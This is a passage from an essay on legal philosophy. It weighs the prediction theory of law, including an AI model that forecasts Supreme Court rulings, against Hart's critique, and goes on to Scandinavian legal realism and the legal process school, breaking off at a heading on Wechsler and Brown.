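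The model predicted case outcomes more accurately than the human crowd, even though the crowd could read commentary and wait until just before the ruling, while the model had to finish when oral argument ended. The crowd was still better at predicting individual votes. Stiglitz's test covered only 56 cases from the term, so the model's lead was three or four cases over the crowd and five over always guessing "reverse." The model was weakest on affirmances, identifying seven of fifteen. In a separate 2026 study, Amit Haim and colleagues prompted general language models without training them further. Those models correctly predicted 76% to 82% of cases for the 2023–24 term, slightly below the crowd that year.

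The model's probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a 70% chance of a vote to reverse, the justice voted that way about 70% of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was about six percentage points. Stiglitz also reports a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The model scored 0.17 on votes, against 0.35 for predicting reversal with certainty every time. That benchmark is easy to beat, since giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal would have scored about 0.23. More usefully for a lawyer, the model was right in every case where it was at least 75% confident.

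Within the term, the model's accuracy rose from 67% for cases decided from March to May to 90% for those decided in June. The Court usually leaves its most controversial cases until June. Stiglitz suggests that these cases are still fairly predictable, because many of them split the justices along familiar ideological lines. The model correctly predicted eight of the nine 6–3 decisions, but only six of the ten 7–2 decisions.

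The model did worst in criminal procedure, where it got six of ten cases right, no better than always guessing "reverse". In cases about judicial power it got eleven of twelve. Stiglitz suggests that criminal procedure may leave judges more discretion, but he also considers that the model may have less information about that field, or that defendants facing prison may press doubtful arguments that a company would drop in a settlement. Ten cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

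### What an accurate forecast shows

Holmes said that even under a despotic emperor with a "whimsical turn of mind", lawyers would look for some order in the emperor's rulings to predict them. The prediction theory can therefore apply even to a capricious ruler, which is both its strength and its weakness. Suppose the judges on one court always apply a clear filing deadline, and those on another always vote for the side their party favors. A forecaster who knew the deadline and the judges' parties could predict both courts perfectly, but could not tell from that accuracy whether the judges were following a rule.

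Stiglitz treats predictability as a rough measure of how well the law can guide people. That seems right for someone who only wants to avoid losing in court. But a rule should still guide people after the judge who applies it is replaced. If the June cases are predictable because of who sits on the Court, the guidance may fail when a justice is replaced, even though the statutes and precedents are the same.

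The model's errors are more informative than its overall score, especially where a justice's legal views and politics seem to favor different sides. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Court held that a ban on false statements to the agency that insures bank deposits does not cover statements that are merely misleading. The model had predicted that Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction. Stiglitz attributes this error to the model relying on their usual lack of sympathy for criminal defendants, when their commitment to a statute's exact words mattered more. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the same two justices voted to uphold a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. The model had predicted the opposite, perhaps because they often side with free-speech claims against regulation. Both explanations are guesses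 made after the fact, but if they are right, the model gave too much weight to ideology in the first case and to legal doctrine in the second. This suggests that neither is enough on its own to predict how a justice will vote.

The timing of the forecast also matters. When Stiglitz retrained the model without oral arguments, its accuracy on cases fell from 82% to 71%, slightly below the accuracy of always guessing "reverse". Its advantage on cases therefore came from the justices' questions, which are available only after the parties have litigated all the way to the Supreme Court. Holmes's client wants to know what will happen before he signs the contract. But most clients ask much easier questions than the ones that reach the justices, and competent lawyers can often answer their clients' questions with more than 82% confidence.

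People who rely on forecasts may also change what courts do. Before the Supreme Court held school segregation unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), even Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case against segregation, doubted that the justices were ready to do so. Stiglitz thinks that a model trained on the Court's past rulings would probably have predicted defeat. If the families had settled or given up because of that forecast, the Court could not have proved it wrong. Forecasts could affect judges too. Chief Justice John Roberts has worried that ruling against a confident machine forecast might take "a great deal of courage". If judges began to follow the forecasts, that alone would make the forecasts more accurate.

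## What does a prediction of punishment leave out?

Holmes's bad man wants to know only what a court will do to him. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) argued in *The Concept of Law* that a theory built on such predictions misses the reason courts act as they do. He wrote some of his arguments against other theorists, chiefly John Austin, who defined law as a sovereign's commands backed by threats, but they also apply to Holmes and the early Llewellyn.

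### Habits and rules

An observer could predict both that most people in a town will go to the cinema on Saturday nights and that men will take off their hats in church, but Hart held that only the churchgoers have a rule. Someone who stays home on a Saturday does nothing wrong, but the churchgoers criticize a man who keeps his hat on. They treat his departure from the pattern as a good reason for the criticism, and at least some of them regard the pattern as a standard for the whole group. Similarly, chess players all move the queen in the same way, but they also have views about how anyone ought to move it.

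Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. A person who takes it uses a rule as a standard for his own conduct and for criticizing others. Unlike the Danish jurist Alf Ross, Hart thought that such a person need not feel any compulsion. A swindler who disappears without paying his rent has an obligation to pay it, even if he feels no pressure to.

Hart's best-known illustration is a traffic light. Someone who watches a busy street for long enough can learn that cars will probably stop when the light turns red. This observer treats the light as a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a signal to stop, and so as a reason to stop. Hart granted that such an observer might predict people's reactions well enough to live among them without getting into trouble. He objected that the observer's description includes regularities in behavior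 but leaves out rules and duties.

Hart also argued that having a duty is different from being likely to suffer for disobeying. A man who handed his wallet to a gunman was obliged to do it, but he had no obligation to. A man called up for military service has an obligation to report, even if he has fled the country or bribed the court and is certain to escape punishment. If "he has a duty" meant "he will probably suffer if he disobeys", it would be a contradiction to say that he has a duty but will get away with ignoring it, yet people often say such things and understand one another.

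Holmes could answer part of this, since his bad man asks only what a court would do if it heard the case, and a court would still punish the fugitive. But the bribed court would not punish the man who bribed it. Holmes would have to say either that the bribe ended the man's duty or that only predictions about honest courts count. The second answer uses the idea of law to define law, because an honest court is one that doesn't set the law aside for money.

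### A judge cannot look up her own ruling

A judge who fines a baker for making his employees work too many hours uses the statute to guide her decision and the baker's breach to justify it. Hart argued that when she calls the statute valid, she is giving "part of the reason" for her decision, not predicting it. If the law were simply what she was about to decide, she would have to know her decision before she could use the law to reach it.

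A trial judge could avoid this by predicting what the appeals court will do, but the justices of a supreme court have nobody above them. Luban suggests that Holmes's judge predicts what later judges will do, but this only postpones the difficulty, because later judges also need a basis for their decisions. If all of them only predicted one another, they would have only each other's guesses to rely on. This argument seems decisive against the prediction theory as a definition of law, because judges use the word "law" for something they consult, and under that definition there is nothing for them to consult.

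Hart used the same point to explain why many forecasts succeed. We can predict that a chess player will move a bishop diagonally because we know the rule and that players accept it. He thought predictions of how courts will rule often rest on the same kind of knowledge. That may be true of most legal advice, but it is less clear for the U.S. Supreme Court, whose rulings Ruger's model forecast fairly well without using the legal arguments.

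### Who counts as a court

Many people in 1905 had opinions on whether New York could limit bakers' hours, but the opinion of the five justices in the *Lochner* majority was a ruling because of rules about who appoints justices, which appeals they may hear and how many votes make a majority. Hart called these "rules of adjudication" and pointed out that they define what a judge, a court and a judgment are. Someone who says that law consists only of courts' decisions, and that there are no rules, therefore has no way to identify which decisions are a court's.

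A realist could try to define a court as whoever the sheriffs habitually obey. Hart answered a similar move by Austin with the example of a king, Rex, who has reigned for so long that his people habitually obey him. When Rex dies and his son takes over, nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying the son, so on Austin's account the son's first order would not be law. Real legal systems avoid this gap because people already accept a rule about who comes next. Likewise, a new justice's vote counts on her first day, before any sheriff has formed a habit of obeying her.

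This defeats the claim that there are no rules at all. But Hart conceded that a more careful skeptic could accept the rules that set up courts and legislatures, and say only that rules about ordinary people's duties are predictions. Hart thought even this version was "obviously false", because people plainly use those rules as standards. They cite them when they make demands and admit fault when they break them. This is an observation about how people behave rather than a point of logic, but it would be hard to dispute for the rules against theft or for driving on one side of the road.

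### Law out of court

Hart asked why a theory of law should care more about the bad man than about the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone will tell him what it is. Most of the time, criminal law works because people find out the rules and apply them to themselves. Courts and penalties are for when this fails. Hart compared theories that start from penalties to a theory of baseball that treats every rule as an instruction to an official, such as telling the scorer to record a run. Someone could rewrite the whole rulebook that way, but a reader would not learn from it how the players use the rules.

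Hart aimed this argument mainly at the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that laws direct officials to apply sanctions. It is also a reply to Holmes's remark about fines and taxes. Unlike the bad man, the puzzled man cares whether he would have to pay a fine or a tax, because a fine is a punishment for doing something forbidden, while a tax is usually charged on something he is free to do. Hart admitted that the distinction can become unclear. If inflation makes a fine trivial, people may pay it cheerfully and stop taking the rule seriously.

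Many legal rules carry no punishment. In England, a woman who wants to leave her house to her niece needs two witnesses to her will. If she has only one, nobody punishes her, but the will is invalid. Holmes could restate this as a prediction that a court will not give the niece the house, and the woman might find that prediction useful. This argument is therefore weaker than the one about the judge. It shows that the bad man is a poor guide to what law is for, but a well-meaning person can often learn what she needs to know from a prediction.

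### Scorer's discretion

A more tempting argument for the prediction theory is that once a supreme court has ruled, saying it was wrong changes nobody's rights. It can then seem pedantic to deny that the law is whatever the court says it is.

Hart replied with a story about a game in which the players at first keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule. Then they appoint a scorer and make his decisions final. Nobody can challenge the score he gives, but he still has a duty to apply the old rule. If he records a run when the batter never moved, the run counts even though he made a mistake. Hart contrasted this with "scorer's discretion", a game in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game the scorer cannot make a mistake, and a player who states the score can only be predicting what he will say. In the ordinary game, a player who states the score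 is applying the scoring rule, as the scorer does, but without his authority.

On this view, a lawyer who told a Utica baker in early 1905 that the hours limit was valid was applying the Constitution unofficially, as well as making a forecast that turned out false. The Supreme Court's ruling overrode her opinion but did not prove that she had misread the Constitution. Harlan and Holmes argued in their dissents that the majority had misread it, which would make no sense in a game of scorer's discretion, where the score is whatever the scorer says it is.

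A final decision, then, can still be wrong. But Hart recognized that an ordinary game can turn into scorer's discretion. If the scorer keeps ignoring the rule and the players put up with it, they are no longer playing the same game. Hart accepted that judges could likewise disregard even the clearest statutes, but he denied that this possibility shows they already do. Promises bind people now, even though everyone might one day stop keeping them. He thought a rule that judges must follow statutes exists only if judges generally comply with it and most of them treat any exceptions as wrong.

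The realists could still be right about a particular court. The finality of its rulings does not show that its judges are free to do as they like, but whether they respect the rules depends on how they decide cases. If they voted for their party's side even when a statute plainly required the opposite, and everyone accepted this, they would be playing scorer's discretion, however learned their opinions were.

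### The settled core and the uncertain edge

Hart thought that rules leave some cases unsettled. A rule against vehicles in the park clearly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule may never have thought of toy cars, so they have not decided whether quiet matters more than the child's fun. Better drafting cannot remove this problem entirely, because legislators do not know everything that will happen or what they would want in every case. The canons of construction cannot remove it either, because they are also rules in general words that someone has to interpret.

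At this edge, which Hart called the "penumbra" of a rule, the judge has to choose, and a lawyer asked what the law is can often give only "a guarded prediction". Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, discusses a 1956 paper in which Hart described this kind of discretion as reasoned and constrained, somewhere between choosing arbitrarily and applying a settled rule. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's most prominent critic, later argued that judges don't have to make law even in these cases.

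The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller attacked the idea of a settled core. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller insisted that the language of a rule could never determine the outcome of a case by itself. His counterexample was a working military truck that local patriots put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule bans it. Fuller seems right that the word "vehicle" alone does not determine which cases belong to the core, but some cases are still clear. Someone who drives across the grass to save five minutes breaks the rule on any sensible view of its words and purpose.

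Hart also conceded a good deal to the realists about the highest courts. In an earlier chapter, he repeated a joke that the Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause means "no w shall be x or y without z", where each letter can stand for almost anything. *Lochner* would then fall in the penumbra, where Hart agreed with the realists that judges choose. He also discussed an English criminal appeals court that ruled in 1950 that it did not have to follow its own precedents when a person's liberty was at stake. Hart thought that whether the court had this power may have been an entirely open question before the ruling. He found it more honest to call the ruling a successful bid for power than to say, as lawyers might afterwards, that the court had always had it. He added that courts can make such bids largely because of the prestige they have earned by following rules in ordinary cases.

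### What the realists can keep

Defenders of the prediction theory often reply that it describes the law from the client's point of view, not the judge's. Hart partly agreed, since he thought any truth in the theory could apply only to statements by private people and their lawyers. But this reply keeps the theory as advice to clients and gives it up as a definition of law. The baker's lawyer and the judge both want to know whether the limit on hours is valid, so if the judge is not asking for a prediction, the law cannot become a prediction just because the lawyer is the one asking.

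Leiter (1997) gives a more ambitious reply in *Rethinking Legal Realism*. He says that most descriptions of realism are inaccurate, and argues that the realists had a theory of adjudication, or how judges reach their decisions, and were not trying to define law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* associates his reading with the view that empirical theories should replace theories of how judges ought to decide. If Leiter is right, Hart refuted a definition of law that the realists did not need. A realist who says that the legal sources leave a case open must have some idea of which sources are legal, so she can hardly believe that nothing is law until a court has ruled.

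This fits Oliphant's study of promises not to compete and Llewellyn's paired canons very well, but it fits less well with the definition of law that Llewellyn gave in *The Bramble Bush* and later withdrew. In *Leiter on the Legal Realists*, Green (2011) also finds a prediction theory among the realists that reduces law to regularities in what officials do, rather than to individual judgments. This version accounts better for the bribed court, whose ruling would be an exception to the regularity. But Hart's distinction between habits and rules still counts against it. The fact that judges have usually enforced a statute does not explain why it would be wrong for a judge to refuse.

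Hart thought skepticism about rules deserved serious attention only as a theory of how judges decide. His answer to that theory is weaker than his attack on the definition. He argued that hunches like Hutcheson's do not show that a judge ignores the rules. A driver who stops at a red light without thinking is still following a rule, because he would cite it if asked why he stopped. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the hunch alone that the rules had no effect. But Hart also imagined a society whose judges decide by hunch and then pick a rule from a catalogue as a pretense. He said it was "surely evident" that most real decisions are not like this, but gave no evidence. His arguments about scorers and kings do not supply it, because they concern what it is to follow a rule, not how often judges do so.

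Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), shows that a judge can take Hart's internal point of view without morally approving of the law. She may apply the law just to collect her paycheck. She only has to be disposed to follow the rules, to criticize people who don't, and to accept such criticism as legitimate. Being an insider isn't enough, though people often equate the two. The bad man is an insider because he lives under the law and has to decide how to respond to it, but he doesn't take the internal point of view. In principle every private citizen could be a bad man, but officials could not all be, because the tests for valid law exist only while officials accept them.

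Critics have objected that a rule does not give anyone a real reason to act just because people treat it as a reason. Shapiro agrees, but he thinks Hart was trying to make sense of how people in a legal system think and talk, not to show that treating a rule as a reason makes it one. If Shapiro is right about Hart, the puzzled man can learn from Hart's theory what it means to have a legal duty, but not why he should carry it out.

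Leiter (2022) argues in "Back to Hart" that later writers misunderstood the internal point of view because they overlooked Hart's debt to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who explained states of mind largely as dispositions to behave. If accepting a rule is such a disposition, researchers can look for it in what judges do. They may not know what to look for, though, because Kaplan (2022) says in *The Internal Point of View* that philosophers still lacked an adequate account of the attitude. Even a judge who clearly has it could fit both Hart's account and the realists'. She might follow plain statutes she dislikes, criticize colleagues who refuse to, and still vote for her preferred policy whenever the rules leave her a choice.

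## Are legal rights and duties only facts of psychology?

A judge who treats a statute as a standard seems to think that it creates duties. In the first half of the twentieth century, a small group of Scandinavian philosophers and lawyers argued that nothing in the world corresponds to that thought. They are also called legal realists, but their movement began separately from the American one and had different motives. Sherbaniuk writes in *Scandinavian Realism* that they wanted to rid law of metaphysics and study it through experience and observation. The Americans mostly asked how judges reach their decisions, while the Scandinavians asked what words like "right", "duty" and "valid" refer to. That question arises even in cases so easy that every judge would decide them the same way.

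### Imaginary powers and real machinery

Axel Hägerström, the founder of Scandinavian legal realism, was a professor of philosophy at Uppsala in Sweden from 1911 to 1933. *The Philosophy of Scandinavian Legal Realism* (Bjarup 2005) explains that he held that the only world is the one in time and space, and that people know it through experience. Hägerström looked in that world for the fact that makes someone the owner of a house. It can't be control of the house, because a squatter may have that. It can't be the state's protection either, because courts act only after someone has interfered with the owner, and help him only if he can prove his case. An owner who has lost his papers may get no help, yet people would say that he still owns the house. Hägerström concluded that a right, as people ordinarily understand it, is an imaginary power over a thing, and that a duty is an imaginary bond.

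Hägerström traced these ideas to Roman law. According to Bueno Assalin's *A Very Scandinavian Saga (Part I)* (2025), he thought that Roman terms such as *dominium* (ownership) came from a belief in mysterious powers that people could control with the right words or gestures. He held that scholars can study people's ideas about duties, but that there can be no science of duties themselves. The history is the weaker part of this argument. Even if Roman buyers believed in magic, someone who signs a deed today may expect only that courts and land registries will treat her differently afterwards.

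Hägerström also attacked the theory of John Austin and Jeremy Bentham that law expresses a sovereign's will. Most laws in a monarchy have no direct connection to what the present king wants. Parliaments often pass statutes as compromises between members who want different things, and some members who vote for a bill have no opinion on it. A statute may therefore express no single will.

His follower Vilhelm Lundstedt, a law professor at Uppsala, put the claim about rights most bluntly. He said the only reality behind a right is that, under certain conditions, a person can sue, win a judgment and have officials enforce it. He concluded that rights don't exist and that talk of them is nonsense. He wanted lawyers to ask what serves social welfare instead of appealing to justice. Alf Ross, another member of the group, later dismissed social welfare as a "chimera".

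In *Law as Fact* (1939), Karl Olivecrona, a law professor at Lund, tried to explain why laws sound like commands and why people obey them if they are not anyone's commands. He called legal rules "independent imperatives", meaning sentences phrased as commands that nobody is giving. His example was the Ten Commandments. Moses is long dead, and someone who doesn't believe in God cannot say who is giving the orders, but the words still influence people who learned them as children.

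Olivecrona thought statutes work in a similar way. A bill is only words on paper until parliament passes it by the constitutional procedure. People then treat the words as binding because they have learned to respect whatever goes through that procedure. Organized force maintains this habit. Officials use force regularly and with overwhelming strength, so most people give up the thought of resisting and seldom feel afraid. He also held that law consists largely of rules about how officials are to use force, and that growing up under enforced rules shapes people's moral beliefs.

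This account explains obedience to a new ruler better than Austin's does, because people already respect the procedure that put the ruler in office. But Olivecrona's claims about training and fear are psychological, and he supported them mostly with everyday observation.

### Ownership as a shortcut

Ross (1899–1979), who taught law at Copenhagen, agreed that the word "right" names nothing, but thought Lundstedt was wrong to object to it. He explained why in "Tû-Tû", an essay published in Danish in 1951 and in English in 1957. It describes the imaginary Noît-cif tribe of the Noîsulli Islands ("fiction" and "illusion" spelled backwards). The tribe believes that a person who eats the chief's food, kills a totem animal or encounters his mother-in-law becomes *tû-tû*, and that anyone who is *tû-tû* must undergo a purification ceremony. A Swedish missionary, whom Ross identifies in a footnote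 as Lundstedt, tells them that the word means nothing.

Ross thought that the missionary was right about the word but had overlooked its function. The statements "whoever eats the chief's food is *tû-tû*" and "whoever is *tû-tû* must be purified" together imply that whoever eats the chief's food must be purified, which is a clear rule that doesn't contain the strange word. Lawyers reason in the same way when they say that a loan creates a claim and that a person with a claim must receive payment on the due date.

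The word "ownership" also reduces the number of rules the law needs. Ross mentions at least five ways to acquire a thing: buying it, inheriting it, possessing it for long enough, taking it when nobody owns it, and receiving it as a creditor when a court enforces a debt. Suppose each has the same six consequences. The person can recover the thing from anyone who keeps it, claim damages from anyone who carelessly harms it, sell it, pledge it for a loan, leave it in a will, and have anyone who takes it punished for theft. Without the word, the law needs a separate rule for each pairing, such as "a buyer can recover the thing" and "an heir can recover the thing", which makes 5 × 6 = 30 rules. With the word, it needs five rules about who becomes an owner and six about what an owner can do, or eleven in all. If the legislature later adds a sixth way to acquire things, it has to write one new rule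 instead of six.

If a status can be acquired in *p* ways and has *n* consequences, linking them directly takes *n* × *p* rules, while using a word for the status takes *n* + *p*. But the word doesn't always reduce the number of rules. With three taboos and one ceremony, the tribe needs four rules if it uses *tû-tû* and only three if it doesn't. Brożek, in *On tû-tû*, adds two more consequences, that the offender is unfit for combat and unfit for hunting, and the tribe then needs six rules with the word and nine without it.

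This method works only as long as each way of acquiring a thing has the same consequences. Suppose a buyer has paid for a painting but left it at the gallery. The law might make the buyer bear the loss if the painting burns, but still let the gallery's creditors seize it if the gallery goes bankrupt. On Ross's account, there is no further question of who really owns the painting. A court that insists on answering that question first may treat fires and bankruptcies alike for no good reason. Felix Cohen made a similar complaint about judges who asked where a corporation was.

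Ross also tried to prove that *tû-tû* refers to nothing. If it means "has broken a taboo", the sentence about eating the chief's food means only that someone who has broken a taboo has broken a taboo. If it means "must be purified", the sentence about purification is trivial in the same way. If its meaning differs between the two sentences, they no longer imply that someone who eats the chief's food must be purified. Ross inferred that *tû-tû* is "a word devoid of any meaning whatever", and that "ownership" is too.

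Brożek objects that the same argument would show that almost any word refers to nothing. If lions, tigers and albino animals are totem animals, and the tribe must worship totem animals with sacrifices, then the same three steps would show that "totem animal" refers to nothing, though Ross never doubted that it refers to something. Brożek concludes that Ross showed only that one can consistently treat "ownership" as referring to nothing, not that one has to. This seems right. A sentence that is true by definition can also be useful, for example to a child learning what the taboos are.

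Ross's view is much milder than Lundstedt's and leaves ordinary talk about rights mostly intact. He accepted that a whole sentence like "this man is *tû-tû*" can be true, and that the tribe can check it by finding out whether the man broke a taboo. In the same way, "Anna owns this house" is true if she bought it lawfully.

Brożek also thinks that Ross undervalued words like "ownership", because they help lawyers with new cases as well as summarize old rules. For example, a legislature that wants to protect inventions can adapt the existing rules of ownership instead of writing entirely new ones.

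### What makes a rule valid law

In his main book, *On Law and Justice*, published in Danish in 1953 and in English in 1958, Ross examined what the word "valid" means in law. His example was section 28 of the Danish Bill of Exchange Act. A bill of exchange is a written order to pay, and under section 28 a person who accepts one has to pay it on the due date. Legal scholars say that this section is valid Danish law. Ross wanted such statements to be testable, like the physics statement that the pressure and volume of an enclosed gas are inversely proportional.

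He therefore proposed to treat the scholar's statement as a prediction. It predicts that if someone sues and the court finds that the defendant accepted the bill, Section 28 will be an integral part of the reasons for the court's decision, provided the circumstances behind the prediction have not changed.

Ross used chess to illustrate the judges' part in this. Someone watching games can't tell whether a move nobody makes is illegal or just bad unless he knows which rules the players regard as binding. Ross thought judges similarly share a set of directives they feel bound by, and that this feeling explains why their decisions are regular enough to predict. He presented this as a synthesis of two older kinds of realism, one that looked for law in people's minds and one that looked for it in the behavior of courts.

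Holmes had also called law a prediction, but he meant a prediction of what the court would do to the client. Ross includes the judge's attitude in the prediction. Suppose lawyers know that the judges on a certain court always rule for employers. On Holmes's theory, that pattern is part of the law there, but on Ross's it is law only if the judges regard "employers win" as a rule they have to follow. A single judge's private preferences therefore don't become law just because lawyers can predict them. But if judges who felt bound by different rules took over the courts, the valid law would change even if the legislature changed no statutes.

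Ross's version is less useful to a client. In 1905 anyone could have predicted that the justices in *Lochner* would reason from the Fourteenth Amendment, because both sides relied on it. The baker could not have learned from that prediction whether he could keep his men at work for eleven hours. Ross discussed how judges interpret rules in a separate chapter, so a rule can pass his test of validity even when it is unclear how judges will apply it.

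The test is also harder to apply than it looks. If "reasons" means the reasons given in the published opinion, anyone can check them, but a judge like Hutcheson, who decides on a hunch, may cite a rule that did not influence his decision. If it means the judge's actual motives, the opinion is only indirect evidence of them.

### Hart, Ross and two Danish words

Hart reviewed the English edition respectfully in 1959, calling Ross "less tortuous and obscure than Hägerström" (quoted in Bueno Assalin's *A Very Scandinavian Saga (Part III)*). But he rejected Ross's analysis of validity, with an early version of the objection he later made in *The Concept of Law*. He argued that a judge who calls a rule valid is recognizing that it meets the system's accepted criteria, so a prediction "cannot be its meaning in the mouth of a judge". Many English-speaking philosophers considered this objection decisive.

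Ross replied in a 1962 review of Hart's book that the translation had led Hart to misread him. Danish has two related words, *gyldig* and *gældende*. Calzetta (2025) explains in *The 'Gældende' Affair (Part I)* that a rule is *gyldig* if, for example, it meets the legal system's own tests for membership, and *gældende* if judges actually use it to justify their decisions. The 1958 translation used "valid" for both, so an English reader could easily conclude that Ross was defining what judges mean by "valid".

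Holtermann (2015), in *This cannot be its meaning in the mouth of the judge*, argues that Hart misread Ross, who was proposing what legal scholars should mean by *gældende* if they want their work to count as science. To say that section 28 is *gældende* is roughly to say that Danish judges think it is *gyldig* and will therefore probably act on it. On this reading, Ross's predictions depend on something like Hart's internal point of view. Holtermann also shows that the 1958 translation left out the word "scientific" where Ross described the statements he was analyzing, and cut long passages that explained his aim. But he thinks a careful reader of even that text should have seen the problem with Hart's interpretation.

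Other scholars see more agreement between Ross and Hart. Svein Eng, in *Lost in the System or Lost in Translation?* (2011), argues that both base law on a shared understanding among people who see themselves as part of a common project. Holtermann goes further in *A Straw Man Revisited* and says that Ross analyzed the internal and external sides of rules more clearly than Hart did.

The new English edition of Ross's *On Law and Justice* (Oxford University Press, 2019), translated by Uta Bindreiter and edited by Holtermann, renders the Danish *gældende* law as "scientifically valid law". Holtermann rejected "law in force" because he thought it would suggest that Ross cared only about outward behavior. Calzetta's *The 'Gældende' Affair (Part II)* (2025) objects that judges put a rule in force by using it, while legal science only records that they do. Ross himself had settled on *vigente* ("in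 force") for the 1963 Spanish edition.

Calzetta gives two examples in which one of the Danish terms applies without the other. Judges may still apply a repealed statute to events that happened before the repeal, so it is in force without belonging to the current system. A very poor country may have a tax on large fortunes that its judges never get to apply, which Calzetta counts as *gyldig* but not *gældende*. The tax is a doubtful example, though, because Ross's test depends on what judges would do if a case came up, and they might well apply it.

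"In force" seems the better translation, but it does not remove all of the disagreement. Holtermann admits that Ross believed judges are mistaken when they call a rule valid, because they take the rule to be true or correct in a way that nothing in the world supports. Some judges may think of rules this way. But a judge who calls section 28 valid may mean only that parliament enacted it properly and that Danish courts accept what parliament enacts. If so, she is right, and Hart describes what she is saying better than Ross does.

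Ross's emphasis on feeling is also hard to defend. Shapiro's judge, who applies the law only for her paycheck, may not feel bound by section 28, yet it is still part of her reasons for ordering the debtor to pay. She fits the wording of Ross's test, but not his explanation of why it works. Section 28 seems to be law in Denmark because judges use it as a standard, whatever they feel about it. This is still a fact about judges, and partly about their minds. But to decide whether a particular debtor owes money under section 28, the court has to check whether he accepted the bill, which doesn't depend on anyone's feelings about duty.

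## Can the duty to give reasons discipline judges?

H. L. A. Hart agreed with the realists that rules leave some cases open, so judges sometimes have to choose. In the 1950s a group of American law professors accepted this but denied that judges may then choose as they like. They thought a judge who has to justify her ruling with the right kind of reasons can make law without imposing her own preferences. Lawyers call them the legal process school, after *The Legal Process*, teaching materials by Henry M. Hart Jr. (no relation to H. L. A. Hart) and Albert Sacks of Harvard Law School.

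Hart and Sacks had expanded their *Legal Process* teaching materials to 1,417 pages by 1958, but they never finished them (Eskridge and Frickey, *The Making of "The Legal Process"*, 1994). Dozens of law schools taught from the unpublished draft anyway, and four of the justices on the Supreme Court in 1994 had taken the course.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

Henry Hart and Sacks asked first who should settle a dispute. Under their principle of institutional settlement, if an institution with the authority to decide has followed the proper procedure, everyone ought to accept its decision as binding until someone properly changes it, even if they think the decision was wrong.

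Duncan Kennedy wrote a critique of the materials as a law student in 1970 and released it in 2022 as *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought*. As he explains the theory, legislatures are suited to deciding whether the law should change, because they have many members who answer to voters and can compromise. Courts are suited to deciding how existing law applies, because they look into particular past events, give written reasons, and face criticism from higher courts and other lawyers. These controls work only while judges stick to applying existing law, so judges should leave other questions to the legislature.

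Judges could still make law under this view. In his classes, Henry Hart discussed an 1854 Massachusetts case about a railroad's liability for goods it had stored after transporting them. He thought the court had to make some law to decide the case, but he criticized the chief justice for asking what would be a good rule. He said a court should reason from "authoritative starting-points" such as statutes and earlier rulings.

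He and Sacks called this kind of reasoning "reasoned elaboration". A judge who applies an unclear rule must make her ruling consistent with the rule's established applications and choose the reading that best serves the rule's purposes. For example, if a speed limit for motor vehicles covers motorcycles, it must also cover a motorcycle with a sidecar.

To find a statute's purpose, the judge presumes that the legislature consisted of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably". Harvard's *The Legal Process School* points out that this presumption is a way of reading statutes rather than a factual claim about legislators. Hägerström's observation that members of parliament often want different things therefore doesn't refute it. But the presumption also means that the purpose comes at least partly from the judge.

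### A murderer's inheritance

One of the problems in the materials, the "Case of the Spoiled Heir", draws on *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Elmer Palmer knew that his grandfather's will left him most of the property. He poisoned his grandfather before his grandfather could change it, then claimed the inheritance. New York's statutes set out how to make and revoke a will but had no exception for murderers.

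A judge using reasoned elaboration would first ask whether the legislature had settled the question. If a statute said that murderers can inherit, she would have to follow it. Since none did, she would ask why reasonable people would pass a law about wills. Presumably they wanted property to go where its owner intended. That purpose is of limited help here, because the grandfather did intend Elmer to have the property, though almost certainly not if Elmer murdered him.

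She would then look for a more general principle in existing law, and find that nobody should profit from his own wrong. To check that the principle is established and not just her own opinion, she would look at how courts had used it. The New York court cited an insurance case in which the U.S. Supreme Court had said that a man who murders someone to collect on the victim's life insurance cannot have the money. Finally, she would ask whether she would apply the principle in similar cases, such as when a daughter kills her father and he left no will. If so, she can rule against Elmer. The New York court also ruled against him, though two judges dissented.

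The method rules out some reasons. For example, the judge cannot rule against Elmer on the ground that his aunts, who brought the suit, need the money more, or that she finds him repulsive.

### Disputes that courts handle badly

Lon Fuller, who had attacked H. L. A. Hart's idea of a settled core, belonged to the same school. He asked which disputes a court can settle by reasoning. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, published posthumously in 1978, Fuller argued that courts differ from other institutions in how people take part in their decisions. People take part in elections by voting, in contracts by bargaining, and in lawsuits by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. Presenting evidence and arguments would be pointless if the judge did not have to decide rationally.

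Fuller thought adjudication works badly for "polycentric" problems, in which each part of the answer depends on the others. In his example, a Mrs. Timken left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get which paintings. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so the museums' lawyers cannot argue about one painting at a time. A judge would be tempted to mediate, or to let one museum divide the collection and the other choose a half.

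He admitted that this is a matter of degree. Suppose a court holds a railroad negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing, and the line has hundreds of similar crossings. Building underpasses at all of them might kill more people in blasting accidents than it saves, but nobody in a suit between one injured person and the railroad has to consider that.

Fuller's Harvard colleague Abram Chayes replied in the 1970s that judges already dealt with polycentric problems when they supervised the reform of prisons and segregated schools. Starting in the nineteenth century, courts had also reorganized more than a thousand railroads. Chayes thought people should judge such work by its results. Fuller's warning about what a court may overlook still seems right, but he had no evidence that courts did worse with these problems than legislatures or managers would have.

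### Wechsler and *Brown*

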